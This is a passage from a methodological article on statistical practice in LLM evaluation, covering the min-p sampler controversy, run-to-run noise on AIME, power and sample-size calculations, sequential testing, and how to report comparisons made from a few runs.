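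Min-p also had more chances at a high score, because it was tested with more settings. Schaeffer and colleagues counted about twice as many for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. They also found that, at temperature 1, the original table reported the higher of two min-p scores (52.0%, not 50.1%) and the lower of two top-p scores (50.1%, not 50.4%). The later version gives 50.4% for top-p. The choice of which score to report changed the comparison about as much as the choice of sampler, and all these gaps are well within the 3.7-point margins of error.

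### A sweep with equal tuning

To compare the samplers fairly, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on GSM8K. They tested nine models from four families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after its final training stage, for 18 models in total. They tried plain sampling, top-k (which keeps the k most probable tokens), top-p and min-p at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. For top-k, top-p and min-p, they also tried six values of the sampler's own parameter, so each of these had 186 settings per model, compared with 31 for plain sampling. They ran every setting with three seeds.

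They then drew N settings of each sampler at random, recorded the best three-seed average, and repeated this 150 times for each N from 1 to 100. This shows the peak accuracy a user could expect after trying N settings. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did best for the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models, although Schaeffer's group had copied it from the Nguyen group's own notebook. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two of the 12 models, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. On the few models with a clear winner, the winner was therefore top-p with the first format and min-p with the standard one.

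The sweep is good evidence against a large, general advantage for min-p in peak accuracy on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the samplers are equal, partly because it compares the maxima of noisy averages. At 60% accuracy on 1,319 problems, the standard deviation across runs is probably about 0.8 points, so a three-seed average has a standard error of about 0.5. If 100 settings were equally good, the highest average would be about 1.2 points above their true accuracy. Giving each sampler the same number of settings makes this bias similar across samplers, but doesn't remove the noise in the difference between them. The 150 repeated draws don't remove that noise either, because they reuse the same runs.

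A second analysis in the same paper is biased against min-p. It subtracts the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best score. With N = 1, one random min-p setting is compared with the best of three random settings, one from each of the other samplers. Together, the other samplers have about three times the tuning budget, so min-p could be as good as each of them and still score lower.

GSM8K is also poorly suited to detecting differences between these samplers. All four are equivalent to greedy decoding at temperature 0, and many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where the samplers hardly differ. We would therefore expect similar peak scores on GSM8K, whether or not the samplers perform differently in creative writing at high temperatures.

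Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that all samplers perform about equally after equal tuning, but add that more research would be needed to confirm this. Finding no difference does not show that the samplers are equal, and they set no margin for an equivalence test. A stronger design would choose each sampler's best setting on half of the problems, then compare only those settings on the other half, using fresh seeds and pairing results by question.

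### What remains of the case for min-p

After hearing the criticism, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study. They had found that the first study's software applied the temperature after discarding tokens, which weakens the effect of both top-p and min-p at high temperatures. The new software applied it before. At temperature 3, stories from top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2 for quality and those from min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8. That gap is about 12 standard errors, so it would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. However, the second study used only one full-length story per setting, whereas the first used three short ones.

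Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody who wants good stories would choose a setting that scores 5.8. At each sampler's best setting, the average quality is 7.6 for min-p and 7.4 for both plain sampling and top-p, with standard errors of about 0.25.

Nguyen and colleagues' table gives min-p a diversity score of 7.8 at temperature 2, the highest in the study, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.8 from the posted data. If 5.8 is correct, min-p's best diversity score is 7.1, almost the same as top-p's 7.0.

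In the final version, published in the ICLR proceedings, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) no longer claim consistently higher human ratings. They instead report advantages "especially at higher temperatures", though the abstract still describes a clear preference for min-p. They also cite outside support from the developers of another sampler, Top-nσ, who confirmed the gains on GPQA and GSM8K at medium and high temperatures, and from a creative writing test by Ilya Gusev. In that test, min-p at temperature 1.5 scored 62, compared with 51.5 for the baseline at temperature 1.

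There is strong evidence that min-p keeps text coherent at temperatures where top-p fails. Schaeffer and colleagues partly accept this, but point out that all the samplers do worse at these temperatures. The evidence is weak that min-p gives better results than a well-tuned alternative.

High temperatures could still be worth using if they give more diversity at the same quality. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with majority voting and 20 settings per sampler, and found that min-p offered better combinations of accuracy and diversity. But they compared curves drawn through each sampler's best settings, so luck inflates both curves. Rerunning those settings would show how much of the gap is real.

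### When a gain lies inside the spread of single runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published reasoning models in one standard set-up, with ten seeds on the small contests. Many of these models were made by further training the same base model, so the claims are about training rather than inference, but the statistical problem is the same. In the paper's opening figure, the gains on AIME'24 fall within the spread of the base model's individual runs, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take to suggest that the newer models are not significantly better.

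Each gain is a difference between averages, so its uncertainty depends on the standard errors of those averages, which are smaller than the spread of single runs. The base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averages 28.7% over ten runs with an SD of 4.8 points, so most of its single runs fall between about 19% and 38%. The standard error of that average is only 1.5 points.

From the published means and SDs, we can test five of the gains with Welch's t test:

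| Model | Mean (%) | SD | Gain over base model | SE of gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.018 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 0.005 |

All five means lie inside the 19% to 38% range. But the gains of FastCuRL and DeepScaleR are significant, even after a Holm correction for all nine models that other groups trained from this base with reinforcement learning. The gain of STILL-3 is significant only without the correction. These results apply only to the 30 problems of AIME'24.

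The paper's text is more accurate than the caption. Hochlehnert and colleagues call DeepScaleR's improvements robust and significant but find no significant improvement for STILL-3 or the Open-RS models.

It makes sense to judge a claim against the spread of single runs when the claim is based on one run, but most of the original claims about these models were based on more. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the original AIME'24 results averaged 16 answers per question for DeepScaleR and 32 for Open-RS. With 32 runs per model and an SD of 6 points, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.5 points. Run-to-run noise therefore can't explain why the gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS disappeared in the re-evaluation.

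Differences in set-up are a more likely cause. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they lowered the limit on answer length or left out the prompt template. On AIME'24, an Open-RS model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. If each cluster's score was a ten-seed average, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 4 points. More seeds would not have corrected a baseline measured with the wrong template.

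Hochlehnert and colleagues also infer that some models are overfitted to older contests, because the models' gains were significant on AIME'24 but not on AIME'25. However, two gains may not differ significantly even when only one of them is significant. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25. These gains differ by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the difference is no evidence of overfitting.

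The case is stronger for LIMR, a model trained from a different base. It gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25. The difference between these changes is nearly five standard errors, which is too large for run noise to explain, although AIME'25 might contain fewer of the problems that this kind of training helps with.

### How the choice of targets limits re-analysis

Re-analysis can show whether a test matches the claim, whether data are missing and whether the arithmetic is right. New runs can also show how much a result depends on its set-up. But these studies can't show how often published claims are wrong, because the critics did not choose the claims at random.

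According to Schaeffer, the min-p critique began when a Stanford student spent three months trying to improve on the method. The student came to suspect that all samplers were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them look best. Hochlehnert and colleagues were responding to a growing number of inconsistent claims about reasoning models. Both re-analyses grew out of doubts about published results, and claims that look doubtful to experts probably fail more often than average.

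The available data also affect which claims critics can check. Schaeffer and colleagues could find the missing third of the ratings only because Nguyen and colleagues had posted the raw data. A paper that publishes only averages can't be checked this way, so its lack of known errors is not a sign of quality. Means, SDs and numbers of runs are enough for the AIME'24 tests above, but a paired test needs the result for every question.

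Critics are as free as the original researchers to choose settings, tests and corrections after seeing the data, and a re-analysis that overturns a famous result attracts more attention than one that confirms it. Critics could limit that freedom by committing to an analysis before looking at the data. To estimate how many claims fail, they would also need to pick papers at random, for example from everything a conference accepted in one year, and publish the confirmations along with the failures.

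## Choosing the number of runs and questions

A's lead over B was 1.33 points, with a p-value of 0.07 on the same 500 questions. If A's true lead on those questions is 1.33 points and we repeated the whole experiment with three runs per method, the question-level test would give a significant result only about 45% of the time. This probability is the test's power. Researchers can calculate it before an experiment and choose the number of runs and questions to match the gain they want to detect. The usual goal is 80% power at the 5% significance level.

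### Power for a comparison of run scores

Suppose both methods have an SD of 1.5 points across runs, and we want to detect a gain of 2 points. With nine runs per method, the SE of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/9), or 0.71 points. The observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.71, or 1.39 points. If the true gain is 2 points, the observed difference varies around 2 with an SD of 0.71, so it exceeds 1.39 about 81% of the time, just above the usual 80% target for power.

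In general, the true gain must be 1.96 SEs to reach the threshold on average, plus another 0.84 SEs to pass it 80% of the time. Setting the gain equal to 2.80 SEs and solving for the number of runs per method, n, gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gain²

The constant is about 16, so n is roughly 16 × SD²/gain². Detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula with the smallest, median and largest SDs from their coding-agent experiment. Their results are the first number in each cell of this table:

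| Gain to detect | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 (t test: 9) | 36 (37) | 51 (52) |
| 2 points | 2 (4) | 9 (10) | 13 (14) |
| 5 points | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| 10 points | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (3) |

The numbers in brackets are the runs needed for a t test. Bjarnason and colleagues call their test a t test, but their derivation assumes a known SD and uses the normal multiplier of 1.96. The multiplier is larger if the SD is estimated from the same few runs that are being compared. Using the larger multiplier adds only one run to the large entries but matters for the small ones. With an SD of 0.7 points, two runs per method would detect a 2-point gain only 36% of the time, not 80%.

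The entries of one run per method make sense only if a longer series of runs has already established the SD, because one score per method gives no information about the spread and so doesn't permit a run-level test on its own. If we know the SD is 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good methods differ by more than 4.2 points only 5% of the time, so a true 10-point gain would almost always be significant.

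With three runs per method, a t test has 80% power only if the true gain is at least about 3.1 SDs. That is 4.6 points for an agent with an SD of 1.5 points, and more than 17 points for the small reasoning models on AIME'24, whose SD averaged 5.7 points.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) examine smaller gains in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The median SD across runs was slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs per agent. By the rule of 16, telling two agents apart on the same model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

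Those counts are probably too low because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the widest gap they observed on each model, and the widest of several noisy gaps tends to overestimate the true difference. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. For the same reason, a pilot study should supply the SD but not the expected gain.

### How far repetition can help

More runs can detect any gain on a fixed benchmark, however small. For new questions there is a limit, because repetition removes only the answer-sampling variance. The most that endless runs can reduce the variance, compared with a single run, is a factor of

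1 + answer-sampling variance / question-sampling variance

Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. Its median in their LeetCode experiment was 1.34, so extra runs can narrow the median model's interval by at most 14% (1 − 1/√1.34). Three runs narrow it by 9%. The ceiling hardly changed between two prompts.

In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, the answer-sampling variance (1/6) is twice the question-sampling variance (1/12), so the ceiling is 3. Compared with one answer per question, K answers multiply the variance by

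(1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. An unlimited number of answers would reduce it by two thirds and make the confidence interval 42% narrower.

When we compare two methods on the same questions, the formula uses the variances of the difference. For A and B these are 0.08 for answers and 0.02 for questions, so the ceiling is 5. For A's score alone it is only 1.33. This table gives the smallest true lead that each test would detect with 80% power on 500 questions, in percentage points:

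| Runs per method | t test on run scores, these questions | Question-level test, these questions | Question-level test, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no test | no test | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Endless | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

With three runs, using the question-level results lowers the detectable lead from 2.7 to 2.0 points without any extra runs. The last column shows that no number of runs on these 500 questions would give 80% power to detect a 1-point lead on questions of this kind.

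A convenient number of runs to stop at is the ratio of the answer-sampling variance to the question-sampling variance, here 0.08/0.02, or four. With four runs, the answers and the questions contribute equally to the variance, and further runs can reduce the SE by at most 29%. The ratio is larger when the methods are more alike. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified questions. The question-sampling SE of their difference was about a sixth of the answer-sampling SE, a variance ratio of 36. Averaging 36 answers per question would let researchers detect a difference about a quarter as large as they could with a single answer. Two settings of one sampler may be at least as similar, but researchers would need a pilot with two or three runs to check this.

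### When to buy runs and when to buy questions

A laboratory that writes its own questions can spend money on more questions or on more answers to each. Suppose each question costs c_q to write and check, and each answer costs c_a to generate. A benchmark of N questions with R runs then costs N × (c_q + R × c_a). For a fixed budget, N is proportional to 1/(c_q + R × c_a), so the variance of the score is proportional to

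(question-sampling variance + answer-sampling variance / R) × (c_q + R × c_a)

When we multiply this out, two of the four terms depend on R. The question-sampling variance times R × c_a grows with more runs, and the answer-sampling variance times c_q/R shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

R* = √(answer-sampling variance × c_q / (question-sampling variance × c_a))

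Suppose a new question costs $5, and one answer from each of methods A and B costs 5 cents in total. For their difference, R* is √(0.08 × 5 / (0.02 × 0.05)), or 20 runs. A budget of $3,000 then pays for these designs:

| Runs per method | Questions | SE of the lead on new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 594 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 582 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 545 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.69 |

Ten runs are almost as good as twenty, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough. Zhou and colleagues also found that the exact number of runs mattered little in their data. If a problem cost 88 times as much as an answer, five runs were optimal for estimating a single model's score. If a problem actually cost 880 times as much, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the optimal number. If it cost 8.8 times as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

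If the questions already exist and are free, R* is zero, and the best plan for new questions is to ask as many different questions as possible once each. This applies to a laboratory that has the budget to run only part of a large benchmark. Once it has used every question, it can only add more runs.

The company Artificial Analysis runs small benchmarks more times than large ones. Kübler and colleagues report that in fall 2025 it ran AIME25, which has 30 problems, ten times and MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, once. Even so, the SE for the same questions could be as high as 2.9 points on AIME25, compared with 0.5 on MMLU-Pro. For new questions the gap would be larger, because ten runs of AIME25 still contain only 30 problems.

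### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a gain on new questions with 80% power:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (Q + V_A/R_A + V_B/R_B) / gain²

Here Q is the question-sampling variance of the difference, V_A and V_B are the methods' answer-sampling variances, and R_A and R_B are their numbers of runs. The gain is written as a fraction, so 1 point is 0.01.

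With three runs each of methods A and B, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 410 questions, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 3,660. With ten runs each, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 2,200 questions, and with unlimited runs it still takes 1,570.

Miller's example assumes no answer-sampling variance and a gain of 3 points. He calculates that detecting this gain takes 969 questions, and so suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two models' scores, but it should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, because each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24. The correction lowers the figure to 727 questions, but 1,000 may still be too few for models that sample their answers. With an answer-sampling variance of 1/6 for each model, detecting the same gain would take about 3,630 questions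 with one run and 1,020 with ten.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups, such as variants of one problem, the variance is larger by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. The required number of questions grows by the same factor.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score's precision depends on the number of sources the problems come from. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had an SD of 2.7 points from draw to draw. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the SD was 9.2 points. The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the sources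 are software repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Earlier results can often supply the variances for such a plan. Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much grouping would increase the SD for a typical other submission. The median error was 3% or less when the tasks came from at least two repositories. These predictions are for a single system's score, but comparing two methods requires the ρ of their differences, which may be lower because a group that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other.

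### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding runs after a nonsignificant result, such as p = 0.07 with three runs, and then testing again increases the chance of a false positive. If two methods are equally good, running a z test after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 runs and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives a false positive 14% of the time. With ten equally spaced tests the rate is 19%, and a researcher who kept adding runs and testing indefinitely would be certain to get a false positive eventually.

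The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. A researcher who wants to check the data along the way can instead plan five tests and use a threshold of 1% for each, which keeps the total false positive rate to at most 5% (the Bonferroni correction).

A sequential test lets us check for a significant difference after every new result. One kind works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that methods A and B are equally accurate. Suppose we run each method once per question and consider only the questions that exactly one method answers correctly. We start with 1 unit of money and, before seeing which method got each of these questions right, bet 20% of our money on A. Our money is multiplied by 1.2 if A is correct and by 0.8 if B is. If the null hypothesis is true, either method is equally likely to be the correct one, so on average we neither gain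 nor lose.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) justifies this test with Ville's inequality, which implies that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of our money *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. We can therefore stop as soon as it does and conclude that A is better, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. After 60 disagreements, A must have won 41 for the money to exceed 20 units, while a one-sided test planned for exactly 60 disagreements would require only 37.

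*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind for repeated runs on a fixed benchmark. Researchers can check the results after every complete run. In the paper's simulations, ordinary t tests produced too many false positives when results were checked repeatedly, even with a Holm correction for the number of models, while the sequential test stayed within the 5% limit.

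On GSM8K, two runs were enough to settle 41 of the 45 comparisons between ten models. Most of these models had very different scores, and the benchmark is large. Three models with similar scores still could not be separated after 20 runs, and a comparison of two inference methods is more likely to resemble that case. In one simulation with 100 questions, the test needed 56 runs to detect 90% of the true differences.

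Gao and colleagues got these fast results on GSM8K by assuming that answers to different questions in a run are independent. They point out that using different seeds doesn't guarantee independence if the runs share a cache or the state of a provider's servers. The safer version treats each run as a single observation, but needs many more runs. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, the main method identified the top four models after four runs, while the safer version still hadn't identified them after 20.

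Researchers can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever method is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule with a precision target set in advance. It tests the rule by running all 2,000 planned trials and comparing the final score with the score when the rule would have stopped. Such a rule is risky if the precision is estimated from a few run scores, because it tends to stop when the scores happen to be close together, and the interval is then too narrow. Using question-level results to estimate the precision reduces this risk.

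### Three, ten or thirty runs

Recommendations of three, ten and thirty runs serve different purposes. The guidance for MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks for agents, recommends at least three seeds because agents' scores vary so much. Three runs are enough to reveal that variation and, with question-level results, to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating it with a pilot of two or three runs, then using the rest of the budget for new questions. Their advice suits measuring a single model's score at a low temperature, but not comparing two similar samplers at temperature 1.

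Bjarnason and colleagues say that ten runs per agent can reliably detect gains of 2 points or more. This holds for an SD of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, and applies only to those tasks. On any benchmark, ten runs can detect a gain of about 1.3 SDs, which is 7.6 points when the SD is 5.7 points, as on AIME'24.

Potatmitis and colleagues chose thirty runs for *ReasonBENCH* based on two calculations. They first found that with five runs per method, a t test has 90% power to detect a 5-point gain only if the SD is no more than about 2.1 points. They then found that it would take nine runs to show that the SD exceeds 2.1 points if it is really 4. They roughly tripled the nine runs to leave room for other analyses.

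The standard power calculation, rather than either stage, gives the number of runs needed to compare two strategies with that SD. Detecting a 5-point gain with an SD of 4 points takes 12 runs per method for 80% power and 15 for 90%. Thirty runs per method would detect a gain of about 3 points.

The *ReasonBENCH* tasks have few questions, which also limits what thirty runs can show about new questions. If two methods had the same variances as A and B, thirty runs on 100 questions would be enough to detect a lead of 1.4 points on those questions, but a lead on new questions of the same kind would have to be at least 4.2 points to be detected.

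## What papers report, and how to report a comparison from a few runs

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced LLM benchmarks at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

That share is approximate, because the 29 reviewers had to use judgment. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement across all the review's questions averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so papers on inference methods may do better or worse.

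### How evaluations of similar models differ

Hochlehnert and colleagues listed how the developers of 21 open reasoning models measured accuracy on AIME'24. The last column of this table gives the SE over runs for a model with an SD of 5.7 points, the average in their own experiment:

| Answers per question | Models | SE over runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.4 |
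| 4 or 5 | 5 | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Not given | 1 | unknown |

The three models with one answer per question used temperature 0, where scores can still vary from run to run. Two of the models with 64 answers also used temperature 0, so only rounding differences could make their answers vary.

The other settings also differed. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the developers used seven software packages besides their own code. Most allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, but three models had a limit of about 3,000. Anyone who copies these scores into one table is comparing set-ups as well as models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs as a minimum. (They call this averaging "bootstrapping", which usually means resampling.)

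Developers commonly report results on small contests like AIME. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Of these models, 61 had AIME 2025 scores and 47 had scores for MMLU-Pro, which has about 400 times as many questions. The index counts two models as separated if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range of scores on the benchmark. On AIME 2025 that threshold is at most 2 points, which is less than one problem is worth, so one lucky answer in one run can separate two models.

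### What checklists ask for

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist, where they state whether the paper gives error bars or other information about statistical significance, at least for its main claims. Under the checklist's guidance, authors should name the source of variability, explain the calculation, and make clear "whether the error bar is the standard deviation or the standard error".

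Some answers are much more useful than others. *Lost in Transmission* (2025) states that all its plots show 95% t intervals across 100 runs, which gives readers nearly everything they need in one line. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports the mean and variance of 16 runs, so readers have to calculate the SE themselves; a variance of 4, for example, means an SD of 2 and an SE of 0.5. *Recurrent Residual Quantization* (2026), on storing a model's numbers at several levels of precision, answers "No" and explains that its results come from single runs without error bars or tests. The answer is honest, but small losses of accuracy matter for this kind of method, and single runs may miss them.

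The checklist allows bars of one standard error if the paper labels them. It recommends reporting a "2-sigma" bar rather than claiming 96% confidence if authors haven't checked that the errors are normally distributed. This advice isn't enough for three runs, because the multiplier for a 95% interval is then 4.3, not 2.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify the number of repetitions. They can do this with a power analysis or by adding runs until the statistics stabilize. The second option is risky with very few runs, because their results may be similar by chance.

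Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes reporting quality (usually the mean), stability (usually the SD) and estimation uncertainty (a confidence interval) as separate entries, which removes the ambiguity of an unlabelled ±. However, its invented example results are unrealistic. One model averages 54% on HumanEval with an SD of 34 points across 100 runs, but if the answers to HumanEval's 164 problems are independent, the SD across runs can't exceed 3.9 points.

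### Error bars in recent papers

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes three inference methods guided by the size of a model's internal activations. It reports an average relative gain of 4.51% across all benchmarks and 9.13% on hard tasks such as AIME, without an interval for either figure. A relative gain is hard to judge without the starting score, since a 9.13% gain could raise a score from 30% to 32.7% or from 70% to 76.4%. On a 30-problem contest, that is 0.8 or 1.9 more problems solved.

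Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, compare two inference modes of one trained model. In full mode the model criticises each step of its reasoning, and in compact mode it only reasons. The scores have no error bars:

| Benchmark | Compact mode (%) | Full mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| AMC23 | 62.7 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Minerva | 27.8 | 27.9 |
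| OlympiadBench | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Average | 48.5 | 48.4 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that users can choose either mode without losing accuracy. They say they used a single seed because one training run takes about five days on 16 GPUs. This justifies training the model only once, but the two modes share the same weights, so comparing them requires no further training.

The data for error bars probably already existed, because the paper reports pass@8, which needs at least eight answers per question, and a score of 27.9% on 30 problems matches 67 correct answers out of 240, or eight for each problem. If we assume eight runs and an SD of 0.6 times its limit, the 95% interval for compact mode's lead is roughly −1 to 5 points on AMC23 and about −1.1 to 1.3 points for the average of the five benchmarks. The data would therefore support a claim that the modes differ little on average on these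 questions, but not that they are equally accurate on each benchmark.

Published error bars can also measure a different uncertainty from the one readers have in mind. Wang calls the intervals on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard incorrect because they include only variation between answers to the same task. Suppose an agent solves 50% of the 89 tasks, with five attempts at each and the same 0.6 ratio. The interval would be plus or minus 2.8 points for these tasks, but plus or minus 8.8 points for new tasks of the same kind.

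The report on Meta's Llama 3 models has the opposite problem. Its intervals allow for the choice of questions but treat each model separately. On HumanEval they extend about 7 points either side of the score, so by that method two models must differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable. According to Wang, many of the differences are smaller than this. He adds that such intervals add no information, because anyone can calculate them from the accuracy and the number of questions. A paired comparison would be more precise, but readers can't make one from the averages.

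Chandrahas ran into this limit when re-analysing the same report's scores for nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Results for individual questions were not public, so he had to use an unpaired test. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, so a paired test might well have found them significant.

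### Three good uses of a few runs

Three runs can serve as a check on a result whose standard error is calculated across questions. *MARO* (2026), which studies question answering on Korean policy reports, calculates paired differences for each question, with standard errors that account for grouped questions. It also generates the answers for each configuration three times to check whether the differences between configurations are stable.

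Repeating part of a benchmark a few times can measure run noise. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) evaluates a tool by the percentage of program lines that its automated tests reach. Three reruns with each of three LLMs on 16 source files, about 10% of the total, gave 48 sets of three results, with an average SD of 3.08 points. Three results give a poor estimate of the SD for one file, but the 48 sets together have 96 degrees of freedom. An average of three-run SDs is about 11% too low, so the typical SD was probably nearer 3.5 points. (Averaging the squared SDs and then taking the square root avoids this bias.) Even so, the standard error of an average over many files was small compared with the tool's gains of more than 10 points. Researchers could use the same design for expensive inference methods if they choose the repeated questions at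 random.

*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) also uses three runs per model and task, but to compare stability. It finds that MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest average variance of the open models in both processing modes. An average over several tasks can support such a claim because it combines many small sets of runs. The paper also suggests why one model varied somewhat less in one mode than in the other, but chance alone may explain that difference, since two other models showed almost none.

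The third use is to test a gain with repeated seeds and report where the test was inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues did this in the RSCALE experiment, which paired runs by seed. The main table gives average scores, and a second table gives the gain, its 95% interval and the p-value for each of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was significant in 36 of them, and in 30 after a Holm correction.

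Five of the nine non-significant results were on AIME25 or AIME26. For example, one model gained 1.67 points on AIME26, with an interval of −3.58 to 6.91. Zhu and colleagues explain that eight runs can't distinguish such small gains from chance on contests with only 30 problems. They also list the temperature (1.0), top-p (0.95), seeds and answer-length limits, so others could repeat the runs.

### A report for three runs

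Suppose the researchers comparing methods A and B from the earlier examples tried five settings of each method on 100 separate questions, then ran the best setting of each three times on the 500 benchmark questions. The left column below gives a full report, and the right column gives a misleading one based on the same data.

| | Full report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, three runs (%) | 71.2, 73.0, 72.4 | not given |
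| Mean, SD, SE | 72.2, 0.92, 0.53 | 72.2 ± 0.5 |
| 95% t interval, these questions | 69.9 to 74.5 | not given |
| Method B, three runs (%) | 70.4, 71.6, 70.6 | not given |
| Mean, SD, SE | 70.9, 0.64, 0.37 | 70.9 ± 0.4 |
| 95% t interval, these questions | 69.3 to 72.5 | not given |
| A's lead on new questions (main result) | 1.3 points, 95% interval −0.6 to 3.2, p = 0.17 | not given |
| A's lead on these 500 questions | 1.3 points, 95% interval −0.1 to 2.8, p = 0.07 | p < 0.05 |

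The text of the full report could read:

> We ran methods A and B three times each on the same 500 questions, with the same model and prompt, a temperature of 0.8 and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Every run had a different seed, and we alternated between the two methods on the server. We had tried five settings of each method on 100 other questions, and we used only the best setting of each in this comparison. We estimate that A's accuracy on questions of this kind is 1.3 points higher than B's (95% interval −0.6 to 3.2, p = 0.17, paired z test on question averages, chosen before the runs). These data do not show which method is better. The accompanying file contains the result for every question in every run.

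The misleading report needs only one sentence:

> Method A consistently outperforms method B (72.2 ± 0.5 vs. 70.9 ± 0.4, p < 0.05).

Every number in that sentence is correct. "Consistently" is based on A scoring higher than B in each of the three runs. The error bars are standard errors, which are narrower than SDs or 95% intervals. The p-value of 0.044 comes from pairing the runs in the order of the table, a method the researchers chose after seeing that other tests were not significant. The sentence doesn't mention the number of runs or questions, the settings tried or the target, so a reader can't find the problem.

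The full report names one main result because the p-value for the benchmark's 500 questions differs from the p-value for new questions. A paper about only these 500 questions would put their interval first. If the methods had differed significantly on the benchmark but not on new questions, the report would need to include both findings.

Papers should report extra details for some inference methods. For majority voting, a paper should give the number of answers per vote separately from the number of runs, because "40 samples" could mean 40 runs or one run that votes over 40 answers. For a search method, it should give the computing budget per question, since a larger budget could explain a gain. For greedy decoding, it should give the hardware, software version and batch settings, because they affect rounding.

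When a paper compares many methods, this much detail won't fit in one table. The main table can give the means and the number of runs, and an appendix can list the individual run scores. A second table, like the one by Zhu and colleagues, can give each method's difference from the baseline and the interval for that difference.

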